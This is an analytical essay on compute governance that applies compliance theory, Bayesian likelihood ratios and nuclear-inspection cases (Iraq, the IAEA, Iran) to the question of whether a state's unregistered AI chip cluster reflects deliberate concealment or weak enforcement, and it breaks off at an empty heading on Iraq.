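# Telling Deliberate Concealment from Weak Enforcement in Compute Governance

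## What compute rules ask of states, and why a breach has two explanations

Compute governance tries to limit or track advanced AI through the hardware it needs. "Compute" means the processing power that trains or runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. A training run fits one AI model using many chips over days or months. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Compute rules can require a state to report large clusters of chips, license big training runs, stop certain chips from crossing its border, or let foreign inspectors in. A state that breaks such a rule may be hiding something, or it may be unable to make its own companies obey. Other governments usually see only the breach, and a response that suits one cause can do damage if the actual cause is the other.

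Suppose a state has promised to keep a register of every large cluster on its territory. Foreign analysts compare chip sales with satellite images and find a building that probably holds 20,000 H100-equivalents (each is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). The building is not in the register.

Either of two accounts could explain the same missing entry in the register. On the innocent account, nine people in the telecommunications ministry run the registry. The law requires "operators" to report. The owner of the building leases its halls to a second company, which owns the chips and assumed that the landlord had filed. Nobody at the ministry has the power to enter a private data centre or would know how to count the chips inside. On the guilty account, the security service told the company to stay off the register, the ministry knew to leave the matter alone,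 and the chips are training a model that the government wants to hide from its rivals.

If the guilty account is true, a foreign government that gives the nine officials ninety days to sort out their paperwork also gives the security service time for a very large training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common for training, and a well-run job might sustain 40 percent of that peak. At that rate, twenty thousand H100s would perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP every second, pass 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, and reach roughly 6 × 10^25 in ninety days.

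### Why the rules attach to chips and training runs

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge compute the easiest of the three to place under controls that outsiders can check, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace. Specialised chips also outperform other hardware by so much that a serious developer can hardly do without them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, recommends tracking chips ahead of data centres. According to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, many data centres train no AI, and the chip supply chain runs through a few bottlenecks.

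Training runs make a reasonable second target because big ones are hard to miss. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that they need chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. But total FLOP is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, and a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer when it is used, without a new training run. MIRI adds that watching large data centres gives a cheat a reason to spread one run across many small sites.

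Daley works through a deliberately demanding version of such rules. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and accept monitoring of it. Each country's law would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence pointed to a breach.

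The rules give a state four jobs. First, it has to make declarations. A declaration is a state's or company's own report of its chips, facilities or training runs, and a discrepancy is any difference between that report and what others measure or find. Second, the state has to license the activities that the rules restrict. Third, it has to inspect its own operators, which in MIRI's account can mean counting chips, checking them for tampering, auditing logs of their activity, and re-running a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. Fourth, it has to admit outside inspectors. The first three jobs require skilled staff, legal powers and money, while the fourth mainly requires the state's permission.

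### Two schools on why states break agreements

Scholars of international law argued over the causes of noncompliance long before anyone proposed a compute treaty. One side, which its critics call the managerial school, holds that states rarely violate agreements deliberately. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives three more common causes.

The first cause of breaches is ambiguous treaty language. Honest parties can disagree about what it means, and some parties deliberately test its limits. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. Soviet radars of one type stood up to 400 kilometres inside the border, so it was arguable whether they complied. A compute treaty would have similar ambiguities, for instance over what counts as a single training run when an operator splits the work between three sites.

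The second cause Chayes and Chayes give is a lack of capacity. They distinguish treaties that govern only what states do themselves from treaties that require states to regulate others, and this distinction matters a good deal for compute. Every state, however poor, can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing. To comply with a treaty on sulphur emissions, a state has to control power stations and motorists. It must pass a law, write regulations, hire people and enforce the result, and any of those steps can fail. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully met the duty to report their annual consumption. An expert group found that most of the non-reporters were developing countries that could not report without technical help. Rich states fail too. Iraq's nuclear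 weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and the ability to control such exports were presumably at their highest.

The third cause is the lag between a treaty and the large economic changes it requires, so an early assessment will show more breaches than a later one.

By this reasoning, the capacity defence should be strongest where private firms own the chips, as in the nine-person registry, and weakest where the government owns them. A ministry may honestly lose track of a leased data hall, but it has much less excuse for losing track of a cluster that its own defence laboratory runs.

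Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but dispute what follows from this, because states choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can keep. The paper compares the managerial school to a school board member who counts no more wrong notes at concerts after rehearsals are cut and concludes that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras had switched to easier pieces.

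They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states would each charge 100 percent tariffs without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the one-time gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the threatened retaliation has to grow too. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, while permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. A penalty deters cheating if the cheater loses at least as much as it gained, whether or not the penalty is fair.

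Downs and colleagues give a real case, the naval limits that the great powers agreed in Washington in the 1920s. Two American aircraft carriers were built at about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Some clauses were vague, but neither vague wording nor a lack of shipbuilding skill explains a cruiser that is a fifth too large, and Downs and colleagues remark that technical and financial aid to the violator would have been irrelevant. They offer such cases as counterexamples and do not claim that these are typical.

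The two schools are closer than their polemics suggest. Chayes and Chayes accept that some breaches are deliberate, and cite the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed out across Siberia. They also expect treaties that touch national security to demand stricter compliance than others. The schools still disagree about how often each cause operates, and the managerial school cannot settle that with data. Chayes and Chayes say outright that they assume a general tendency to comply because the assumption is useful, and that no statistics could confirm it. An analyst looking at the unregistered cluster therefore cannot treat their claim that most breaches are innocent as a measured rate.

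Depth is probably the better guide for compute. A duty to register clusters that companies already advertise requires little change in behavior, and the managerial account fits it well. A cap on training runs requires the leading state to give up something it wants badly. Daley argues that if a large enough lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader has no reason to accept even a monitoring system that only gives warning.

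### What the wrong diagnosis costs

Each school's remedy follows from its explanation of why states breach. The managerial school treats a breach as a problem for the parties to solve together, through better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial assistance, and more transparency. The enforcement school wants a penalty large enough to remove the gain from breaching.

If the nine officials are telling the truth, sanctions would leave their registry just as under-staffed. Sanctions would also show every other under-staffed registry that admitting to a gap brings punishment, and they would invite retaliation, which Chayes and Chayes think can easily do more harm than a minor breach did. If the security service is behind the blank entry, a training mission would show the state what foreign inspectors look for and give it months of consultation in which to keep computing. Daley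 says a system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the model exists and someone has copied it.

### Tolerated evasion, and whose intent is in question

Some breaches come from unwillingness to enforce a rule, rather than from incapacity or deceit. Until the 1990s, member states of eleven international fisheries commissions persistently broke catch limits. Monitoring boats is costly, so capacity played some part, but Downs and colleagues report a consensus that the rich states among the main violators could have done it. These states saw little reason to press their own fishermen to obey rules that other countries' fishermen would probably ignore, but no ministry ordered the overfishing or needed to hide it.

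That gives three explanations for a breach. Capacity failure is a breach that happens because a state lacks the staff, law, money or knowledge to prevent it. Wilful evasion is a breach that the state's authorities direct and try to hide. Tolerated evasion is a breach by private actors that the authorities could stop but choose not to. Tolerated evasion is the hardest to handle because the government can claim, almost truthfully, that it is unable to detect breaches. Training courses will not fix the problem, and there may be no secret order for an investigator to find. Penalising the state for tolerating breaches might work, as might showing it that its rivals are being held to the same rule.

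All three definitions turn on what the authorities knew and did, and "the authorities" are not one person. At least three actors stand behind an unregistered cluster:

- The company may hide it from its own government, to avoid a fee or to keep a customer's secret.
- An official may know and stay quiet, for a bribe or out of loyalty to a ministry that never wanted the treaty.
- The government may have ordered the whole thing, or may learn of it from a foreign newspaper.

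Daley notes that laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies would carry out much of any agreement, and that each "has different secrets and incentives." So a forged invoice is good evidence of the forger's intent but poor evidence of the cabinet's.

Sometimes a rule can target companies directly, so that nobody has to establish what their home governments intended. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, with little success. It then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

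### Which rules exist in December 2026

No agreement between the United States and China limits chips or training runs. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). When their leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*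 (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting President Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while President Xi called for cooperation on safety.

The binding rules are national or regional. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, and tightened those controls again in mid-November. The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission. That duty falls on companies and gives no foreign state a right to inspect. All more ambitious rules are still proposals, including Daley's test case and MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Governments therefore already have to deal with chips getting past export controls, but can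 only prepare for an undeclared training run that breaches a treaty.

### Four signatures

A signature is an observable pattern that is more likely if a state is evading the rules wilfully, or tolerating evasion, than if it lacks the capacity to enforce them. Four come up repeatedly when one state accuses another of concealment. The first is obstruction, in which a state delays, narrows or refuses inspectors' access to particular places, people or records. The second is error that favours the violator, where the mistakes in a state's declarations consistently benefit it, although honest mistakes should sometimes hurt it. The third is concealment more skilled than the state's other work, as when a registry with disordered files misses a cluster hidden behind well-built shell companies and a disguised power supply. The fourth is concentration on valuable capabilities, where a state meets its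 routine obligations fairly well but fails on the chips, sites and training runs that matter most to its power.

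## How a pattern of conduct becomes evidence of intent

Some states with nothing to hide also show the four signatures. A ministry hiding a cluster will turn inspectors away, but a ministry embarrassed by its poor records may do the same. A refusal is evidence of concealment only to the extent that ministries with something to hide refuse more often than ministries with poor records.

### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

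The likelihood ratio measures that difference. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a state is evading, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state merely lacks capacity. If 60 percent of evading states would refuse a visit, against 15 percent of states that merely lack capacity, the ratio for a refusal is 60/15, or 4. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not help distinguish the two explanations, however alarming it looks, and a ratio below 1 favours lack of capacity.

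Bayes' rule shows how far the evidence should move an opinion. In odds form it is a single multiplication:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence. Odds of 1 to 3 mean one chance of evasion for every three of capacity failure, so the probability of evasion is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. A refusal with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57 percent.

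Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, describes in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* how the agency tried out this form of the rule. Analysts judged only the ratios, and a computer kept the running odds. For example, if an analyst thinks a troop deployment to a border is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2. To get that figure, the analyst has to suppose each hypothesis true in turn and estimate how likely the deployment would then be, without defending a favourite. Critics complained that no two analysts would agree on the number. Zlotnick reports the reply that analysts disagree just as much when they write "probably", but using the same word hides their disagreement.

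The same figures also determine how much cooperation lowers the odds of evasion. If 60 percent of evaders refuse a visit, 40 percent allow one, compared with 85 percent of states that lack capacity. Allowing a visit therefore has a likelihood ratio of 40/85, or about 0.47, which only roughly halves the odds of evasion. If refusal raises the odds, cooperation must lower them, so an analyst who finds that both raise the odds has made a mistake.

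### Multiplying four signatures

The numbers in the next table are invented to show the arithmetic. An analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the unregistered cluster reflects evasion, wilful or tolerated, and then observes all four signatures.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of evasion afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Obstruction of inspectors | 4 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
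| Errors that favour the state | 2 | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| Unusually skilled hiding | 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Concentration on valuable capabilities | 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

None of these ratios is large. An observer who saw only the biased errors would raise their estimate from 25 to 40 percent and could reasonably do nothing. The result is strong because the ratios are multiplied together, but most of its weaknesses also come from that multiplication.

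The example treats wilful and tolerated evasion as a single explanation, so the 94 percent does not distinguish between them. Doing so would require a different set of ratios. A government that merely tolerates chip smuggling by traders has little reason to build a disguised power supply, so skilled hiding by the state should favour wilful evasion over tolerated evasion quite strongly. Errors in the register might not help distinguish the two at all.

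### Signatures that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signatures are independent under each explanation. Among states that lack capacity, those that obstruct inspectors must be no more likely than the rest to hide things well, and the same must be true among evaders.

This could easily fail, for example if a security service guards the building. Such services routinely keep foreigners out and disguise their sites, whatever is inside. Once the analyst has seen the obstruction, the skilled hiding is equally likely under either explanation, so its ratio is 1 instead of 3. The pair then counts once, with a ratio of 4, and the combined ratio is 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 instead of 48. The final odds are 16 to 3, a probability of 84 percent. The chance that the state is innocent rises from about one in seventeen to about one in six.

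Zlotnick calls this the problem of nonindependence, and his example shows how it can leave a striking piece of evidence with almost no value. A big power threatens a small neighbour, and then reports arrive that the big power's troops are moving to the border. Analysts already believe from the warnings and propaganda that it is at least applying extreme pressure. Troop movements are almost as likely in a bluff as in an invasion, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Similarly, an analyst who already knows that a data centre does some kind of secret military work learns little from a refused visit, because an army would keep foreign inspectors out of a missile-design centre too.

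Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence agencies treated dependent pieces of evidence as if they were independent. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from a presidential inquiry into the failure, quotes a CIA analyst as saying that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons "was built on" confidence about its biological ones. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons facilities came in turn from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also noted that daily reports on one topic look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

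A related weakness is that doubt accumulates along a chain of inferences. Satellite pictures showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition depots. Analysts took the trucks as a sign of chemical weapons, took the number of trucks as a sign that the army already held such weapons, and concluded that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. If, for illustration, they had been 80 percent sure of each of these three steps, given the one before, they would have been only 51 percent sure of the whole chain. The commission complained that analysts did not carry the doubt forward from each step to the next.

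### Base rates that nobody has measured

The starting odds matter as much as the signatures do. With the same ratios, the invented example gives these results:

| Probability of evasion before the evidence | After four independent signatures | After counting obstruction and hiding once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 46% |
| 25% | 94% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

Two analysts can agree about every piece of evidence and still reach different conclusions because they began with different estimates of how often breaches are deliberate. An analyst who thinks that one breach in twenty is deliberate can see all four signatures, allow for the shared cause, and still believe that the state is more likely innocent than not. Given the same evidence, a colleague who starts at even odds will be almost certain that the state is guilty.

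There is no record of past compute breaches to settle their dispute, because no treaty has yet produced one. The number of chips that might be in the wrong place is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities. The lack of a known owner is not itself a breach, and most of these chips may be in ordinary commercial server rooms.

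The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a list of open questions about a proposed AI deal between the United States and China, says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A reader's comment below it quotes the team's estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The top of that range is fourteen times the bottom. The estimate also concerns only China's ability to conceal a project, while the prior odds depend on whether it would try.

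The safest course is probably to publish the likelihood ratios and let each reader supply the starting odds. Governments that disagree about how far to trust the accused state may still agree that its refusal was four times as likely under one explanation as the other.

### Breaches that nobody finds

Amrom Katz, a former head of the verification section of the US arms control agency, described the selection problem during the 1970s debate over missile limits. "We have never found anything that the Russians have successfully hidden," he said, as quoted by Moss (1979) in *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?*.

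The starting odds for a known breach depend on how easily analysts find each kind of breach. Suppose half of all breaches are deliberate, and analysts find nine in ten of the capacity failures, because nobody hides those, but only three in ten of the evasions. The odds that a known breach is deliberate are then 1 to 3. The example's modest starting odds would therefore be right for a breach that analysts have already found, but a government that used the same record to estimate how much cheating goes on would conclude that a quarter of all breaches are deliberate, when the true share is half.

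It also distorts the ratios. Every known case of concealment eventually failed, so analysts learn about evaders' habits from the clumsier ones. For compute, the known cases will also lean towards big sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and think that satellites might miss anything smaller. The unregistered building holds 20,000 H100-equivalents, about twice that limit. A careful evader would have stayed below it, so the find is evidence against a skilled and determined effort to hide, but weak evidence, since the evader may have had no choice about the size.

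### Looking hardest at states already under suspicion

Analysts look where they expect to find something. If two states each have ten unregistered clusters, and analysts examine four-fifths of the first state's territory and one-fifth of the second's, they will find about eight clusters in the first and two in the second, a difference due entirely to how much of each state they searched.

Analysts watching tanker trucks in Iraq believed that activity at suspected chemical sites had increased from March 2002. But the United States expanded its satellite coverage of those sites in the same month, and the commission judged that the apparent increase may have come at least partly from the extra pictures. Analysts thought the Al Musayyib barracks was one of the most incriminating sites, but satellites had not regularly photographed it before that month, so nobody knew how many trucks normally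 went there. After the war, imagery analysts looked again and concluded that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and supply work.

Distrust also affects how people interpret what they find. The commission criticised analysts for letting a hypothesis harden into a presumption. It did not blame them for starting with the hypothesis that Iraq still had forbidden weapons, since Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had hidden its programmes well. But analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no such weapons, and some read contrary evidence as proof of better hiding. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies decided they were for enriching uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and the tubes had exactly the dimensions and material of those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts treated the explanation as a cover story. They would have raised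 their odds of guilt whether or not the tubes matched the rockets. Likelihood ratios do not allow this, because if a mismatch raises the odds, a match must lower them.

A government's bad record can properly raise the prior odds of deliberate concealment. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021), a set of case studies of treaty violations, first asks whether the character of each violator's government inclined it to cheat, and suggests that secretive authoritarian regimes may be prone to it. Analysts go wrong if they use the regime's character to set the prior and then use it again to interpret every new fact. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations about an intercepted order from one Iraqi commander to another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. He presented it as proof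 that Iraq was obstructing inspectors. A later Pentagon study found that this interpretation was mistaken, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, which attributes the mistake to preconceptions created by Saddam Hussein's record.

Heuer (1999) describes a more general bias in the same direction. He warns in the chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that people overestimate how far other countries follow a coherent, coordinated plan. Foreign observers can therefore mistake a mix-up between a telecommunications ministry and a landlord for deliberate policy.

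### Why a serious breach need not be a deliberate one

The size of a breach is evidence of intent only if deliberate breaches tend to be larger than accidental ones. Twenty thousand missing H100-equivalents are more dangerous than two hundred, but the greater danger doesn't by itself show that anyone hid them deliberately. The nine officials in the telecommunications ministry miss any building whose landlord fails to file, however many chips it holds. If a hall with twenty thousand is as likely to drop out of the register by accident as by design, its size has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way.

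Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks are called "safeguards", and the agency's board of governors decides whether a state is in noncompliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, recalls that the board considered South Korea's and Egypt's failures to declare nuclear material or activities very serious but found neither state noncompliant. He sees poor training, regulators without enough independence and a weak safeguards culture in both cases.

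Carlson adds, however, that some omissions, such as failing to declare an enrichment plant, are so serious that diversion to weapons becomes the most likely explanation. Such an omission probably points to intent because a government can hardly forget a plant that took years of specialised work, rather than because the plant is dangerous. A defence laboratory's own cluster is just as hard to forget, whereas the same chips in a leased hall would be easier to overlook but no less dangerous.

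The more serious a suspected violation is, the less certainty a government should need before it acts. A one-in-five chance of a secret run on 20,000 H100-equivalents may justify an urgent demand for access, but the seriousness of such a run does not raise the probability that it happened.

### Seven nuclear cases

The ratios so far have been invented, but Carlson (2009) provides a small set of real cases. *Defining Noncompliance*, written when he headed Australia's nuclear safeguards office, sets out five factors for seven states. By then the IAEA board had found five of the states noncompliant and had declined to make that finding for the other two, South Korea and Egypt.

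| State | Diversion or weapons purpose | Programme with weapons-related parts | Undeclared fissile production | Plans to scale up | Obstructed inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | yes | planned | yes | yes | no |
| Iraq | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| North Korea | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Libya | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Iran | under investigation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
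| South Korea | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Egypt | no | no | yes | no | no |

Fissile material here means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the stuff of bombs. All seven states get a "yes" for producing it without a declaration, so the most alarming-sounding factor separates nothing. Its ratio is 1. (Carlson notes that Egypt only irradiated and dissolved very small quantities of uranium and thorium and never separated any plutonium or uranium-233. With a "no" for Egypt the ratio would be 2, which rests entirely on how one counts a single laboratory.)

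Obstruction is a better indicator of noncompliance. Three of the five noncompliant states obstructed inspectors, and neither of the other two states did. These counts give obstruction an infinite likelihood ratio, but two states are far too few to support it. Adding one imaginary case to every count, a common precaution with small samples, lowers the ratio to about 2.3. The absence of obstruction is more instructive, because it makes noncompliance less likely without ruling it out. Two of the five noncompliant states, Romania and Libya, did not obstruct inspectors, compared with both of the other states. That gives a ratio of 0.4, enough to lower the probability of noncompliance from 50 to 29 percent.

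Adding Syria, which the board found noncompliant in 2011, would strengthen the pattern a little. Carlson wrote in 2009 that Syria was refusing access to several suspect locations. Going by that description, obstruction would appear in four of six cases.

The remaining factors separate the two groups almost perfectly, which is suspicious. Carlson explains that the board weighed several factors in reaching its decisions. If the board treated an intention to scale up as a reason to find noncompliance, the two will line up in his table whether or not the board was right. The table is therefore poor evidence of which states meant to cheat, though it is good evidence of how the board reasons.

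The verdicts are also an imperfect measure. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) argues that the IAEA reported violations by Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt inconsistently. Carlson thinks Iran was clearly noncompliant in 2003, and that the board waited until 2006 because members feared the consequences of saying so. IAEA staff also resolved lesser cases of undeclared material without involving the board, so the table omits most innocent failures. A proper test of any signature would need states whose intentions were later revealed by independent sources, such as defectors or captured archives, and it would also need to include routine cases.

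### Telling an inadvertent failure from a deliberate one

Carlson's article also offers guidance for a single case. To judge whether a failure to declare was inadvertent, he suggests looking at:

- whether there is evidence of deliberate falsehoods or efforts at concealment;
- the nature of the nuclear material, particularly whether it is fissile;
- the nature of the activities, and whether they relate to producing fissile material or to other processes that could be relevant to weapons.

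Falsification is the most direct evidence of intent, because people seldom forge records by accident. The questions about material and activities both concern the value of what went undeclared, and they overlap. A state with undeclared separated plutonium has presumably also been reprocessing fuel, so an analyst who multiplies separate likelihood ratios for the material and the activity will count the same fact twice.

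The question about material is much less useful for chips. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, and a state has reason to keep count of it, but an H100 can train a model for designing weapons one day and one for recommending films the next. Inferring intent from compute therefore has to depend more on what the chips were doing and whether anyone lied about them.

Carlson also thinks the state should have to show that it had no forbidden purpose once inspectors have established a significant failure to declare and the purpose is not clearly peaceful. His reason is that inspectors will almost never catch a weapons programme in the act. In Bayesian terms, he proposes prior odds above even that the purpose was forbidden. A similar shift in the burden of proof misled analysts on Iraq, but they in effect asked Iraq to disprove weapons that nobody had seen, whereas Carlson's presumption starts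 from an omission that inspectors have found. The IAEA's rules also oblige the board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and to take the answer into account. This safeguard works only if a good answer, which usually consists of records, interviews and access to the site, can lower the odds.

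## Obstruction of inspectors

A state accused of concealment can respond by opening buildings, handing over records and letting inspectors talk to its people, and it can refuse or stall at any of those points. In the table, a foreign team wants to examine the unregistered building with its 20,000 H100-equivalents. "Sampling" at a nuclear site means wiping surfaces for traces of uranium, but in a data centre it would mean re-running some of the logged computations.

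| Step | State that lacks capacity | State protecting legitimate secrets | State concealing a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The letter sits in the wrong ministry | Officials ask what the team needs to see, and who is coming | Officials deny the team's right to ask |
| Reply | Late and incomplete, as for every other building | Prompt, with a list of what is off limits and why | Slow or silent about this building only |
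| Access | The ministry has no power to open the door, but asks the owner | Escorts, covered screens, an agreed route | Entry after weeks, and to some halls only |
| Sampling | Nobody can run the test, so the team runs it | The test runs on site and only the result leaves | Refusal, or an offer of different machines |
| Records | Gaps throughout | Blacked-out passages that a neutral expert may check | Logs missing for the weeks in dispute |
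| Interviews | Staff are vague and contradict each other | An official sits in and bars some topics | Key staff are unavailable, or give one rehearsed account |

Inspectors have the most difficulty telling evaders from states with legitimate secrets, because both restrict access. A data centre may hold a company's unreleased model, which is worth stealing, or military work that no compute rule forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, accepts that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres.

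A state's refusal of full access is usually less informative than what it offers instead. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules, an inspected state may cover equipment, switch off screens and limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random, provided it makes a reasonable effort to settle the concern in other ways. The draft treaty similarly allows more automated monitoring and fewer physical visits at sensitive sites. A government that also rejects such terms cannot explain its refusal by secrecy alone. Incapacity doesn't explain it either, since a ministry that cannot count chips has reason to accept help from inspectors, although some governments will refuse help out of pride or fear of spies.

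### Timing and selectivity

Incapacity tends to affect everything a ministry does. If the nine officials in the telecommunications ministry admit inspectors to twelve data centres late and in confusion, the same treatment at a thirteenth is weak evidence of concealment. A flat refusal at the thirteenth alone is stronger evidence, as when North Korea barred inspectors from two suspected nuclear waste sites in 1993. But the analyst has to compare sites of similar sensitivity, because an honest state also guards its missile laboratory more closely than its web hosts.

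Delays also need to be compared with the ministry's usual response time. A forty-day wait is not evidence of concealment if the ministry takes forty days to answer every letter. Concealment becomes more likely if it used to reply in five days and slowed down the week foreign analysts published a picture of the building. Even then it isn't certain, because an accusation also brings in lawyers and nervous superiors, who can slow a reply.

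Clean-up before access is probably stronger evidence of concealment than either, because an under-staffed state seldom spends money renovating only the building inspectors have asked to see. Data centres replace their machines every few years, so it matters whether the operator ordered the new ones before or after the inspectors' request. Clean-up may also work better at data centres than at nuclear plants, because an operator can overwrite logs in minutes, while uranium particles can survive fresh paint and new floors.

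Officials who don't know what happened will change their account as they find out. Their corrections come at unpredictable times, and some make the state look worse than anyone had alleged. An evader tends to correct its account after inspectors discover something, and to admit only what they have already found.

### Iran, 2003 to 2025

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, and Iran declared it the following February. The IAEA then asked to visit the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iranian officials replied that the country had no undeclared nuclear material and that the agency therefore had no right to look. *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* (Ford 2012) describes what followed. Ford is a former American arms-control official and a severe critic of Iran, but the events are well documented. Iran delayed the visit while it renovated the building,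 but inspectors' samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there, using uranium gas that it had imported in 1991 and not reported until February 2003. It had earlier said that some of the missing gas had evaporated through leaky valves.

The IAEA concluded that Iran had left many aspects of its programme undeclared, and called these omissions "breaches of its obligation to comply with that Agreement". It also faulted Iran for concealment and for providing misleading information.

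Iran attributed the highly enriched uranium particles to contamination on second-hand parts from abroad. This explanation held up better than Iran's others. In September 2005, the IAEA reported that its sampling tended to support it for most of the particles.

Iran often gave legal reasons for its later refusals. In March 2007 it suspended a 2003 commitment to report new nuclear facilities as soon as it decided to build them. It returned to a 1976 rule that required it to submit the designs only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the newer rule, and Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, defended that position. Ford replies that Iran had repeatedly changed such arrangements by simple agreement.

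A legal objection like this can be sincere, but this one looks less so because satellite images show work resuming in 2006 at Fordow, an enrichment site that Iran kept secret until 2009. Iran also cited the suspension when it refused visits to its reactor at Arak, although the suspended rule governed when Iran had to hand over designs, not visits.

Iran also altered sites other than Kalaye. Between August 2003 and March 2004 it demolished buildings and removed soil at Lavizan-Shian in Tehran. Iran said the defence ministry had to return the land to the city. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to see a building at the Parchin military complex, and satellites then recorded months of demolition and earth-moving around it. In 2019 and 2020 the agency sought access to three more sites: Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. Iran kept inspectors out of two of them until August 2020. Samples from all three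 contained man-made uranium particles.

On 9 June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board that Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers about the particles and had "sought to sanitize the locations". Three days later the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in noncompliance. The resolution cited Iran's many failures since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation" on undeclared material and activities at several sites.

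The IAEA had by then concluded that the three places belonged to a structured secret programme that ended in the early 2000s, and it reported no credible sign that such a programme was still running. States can obstruct inspectors for years to avoid admitting what they did long ago, so Iran's obstruction was good evidence of an old breach but much weaker evidence of a current one.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote, the United States followed nine days later, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran's refusals since then are weaker evidence of concealment, because a state with nothing hidden would also hesitate to show foreigners which of its buildings had survived.

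### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

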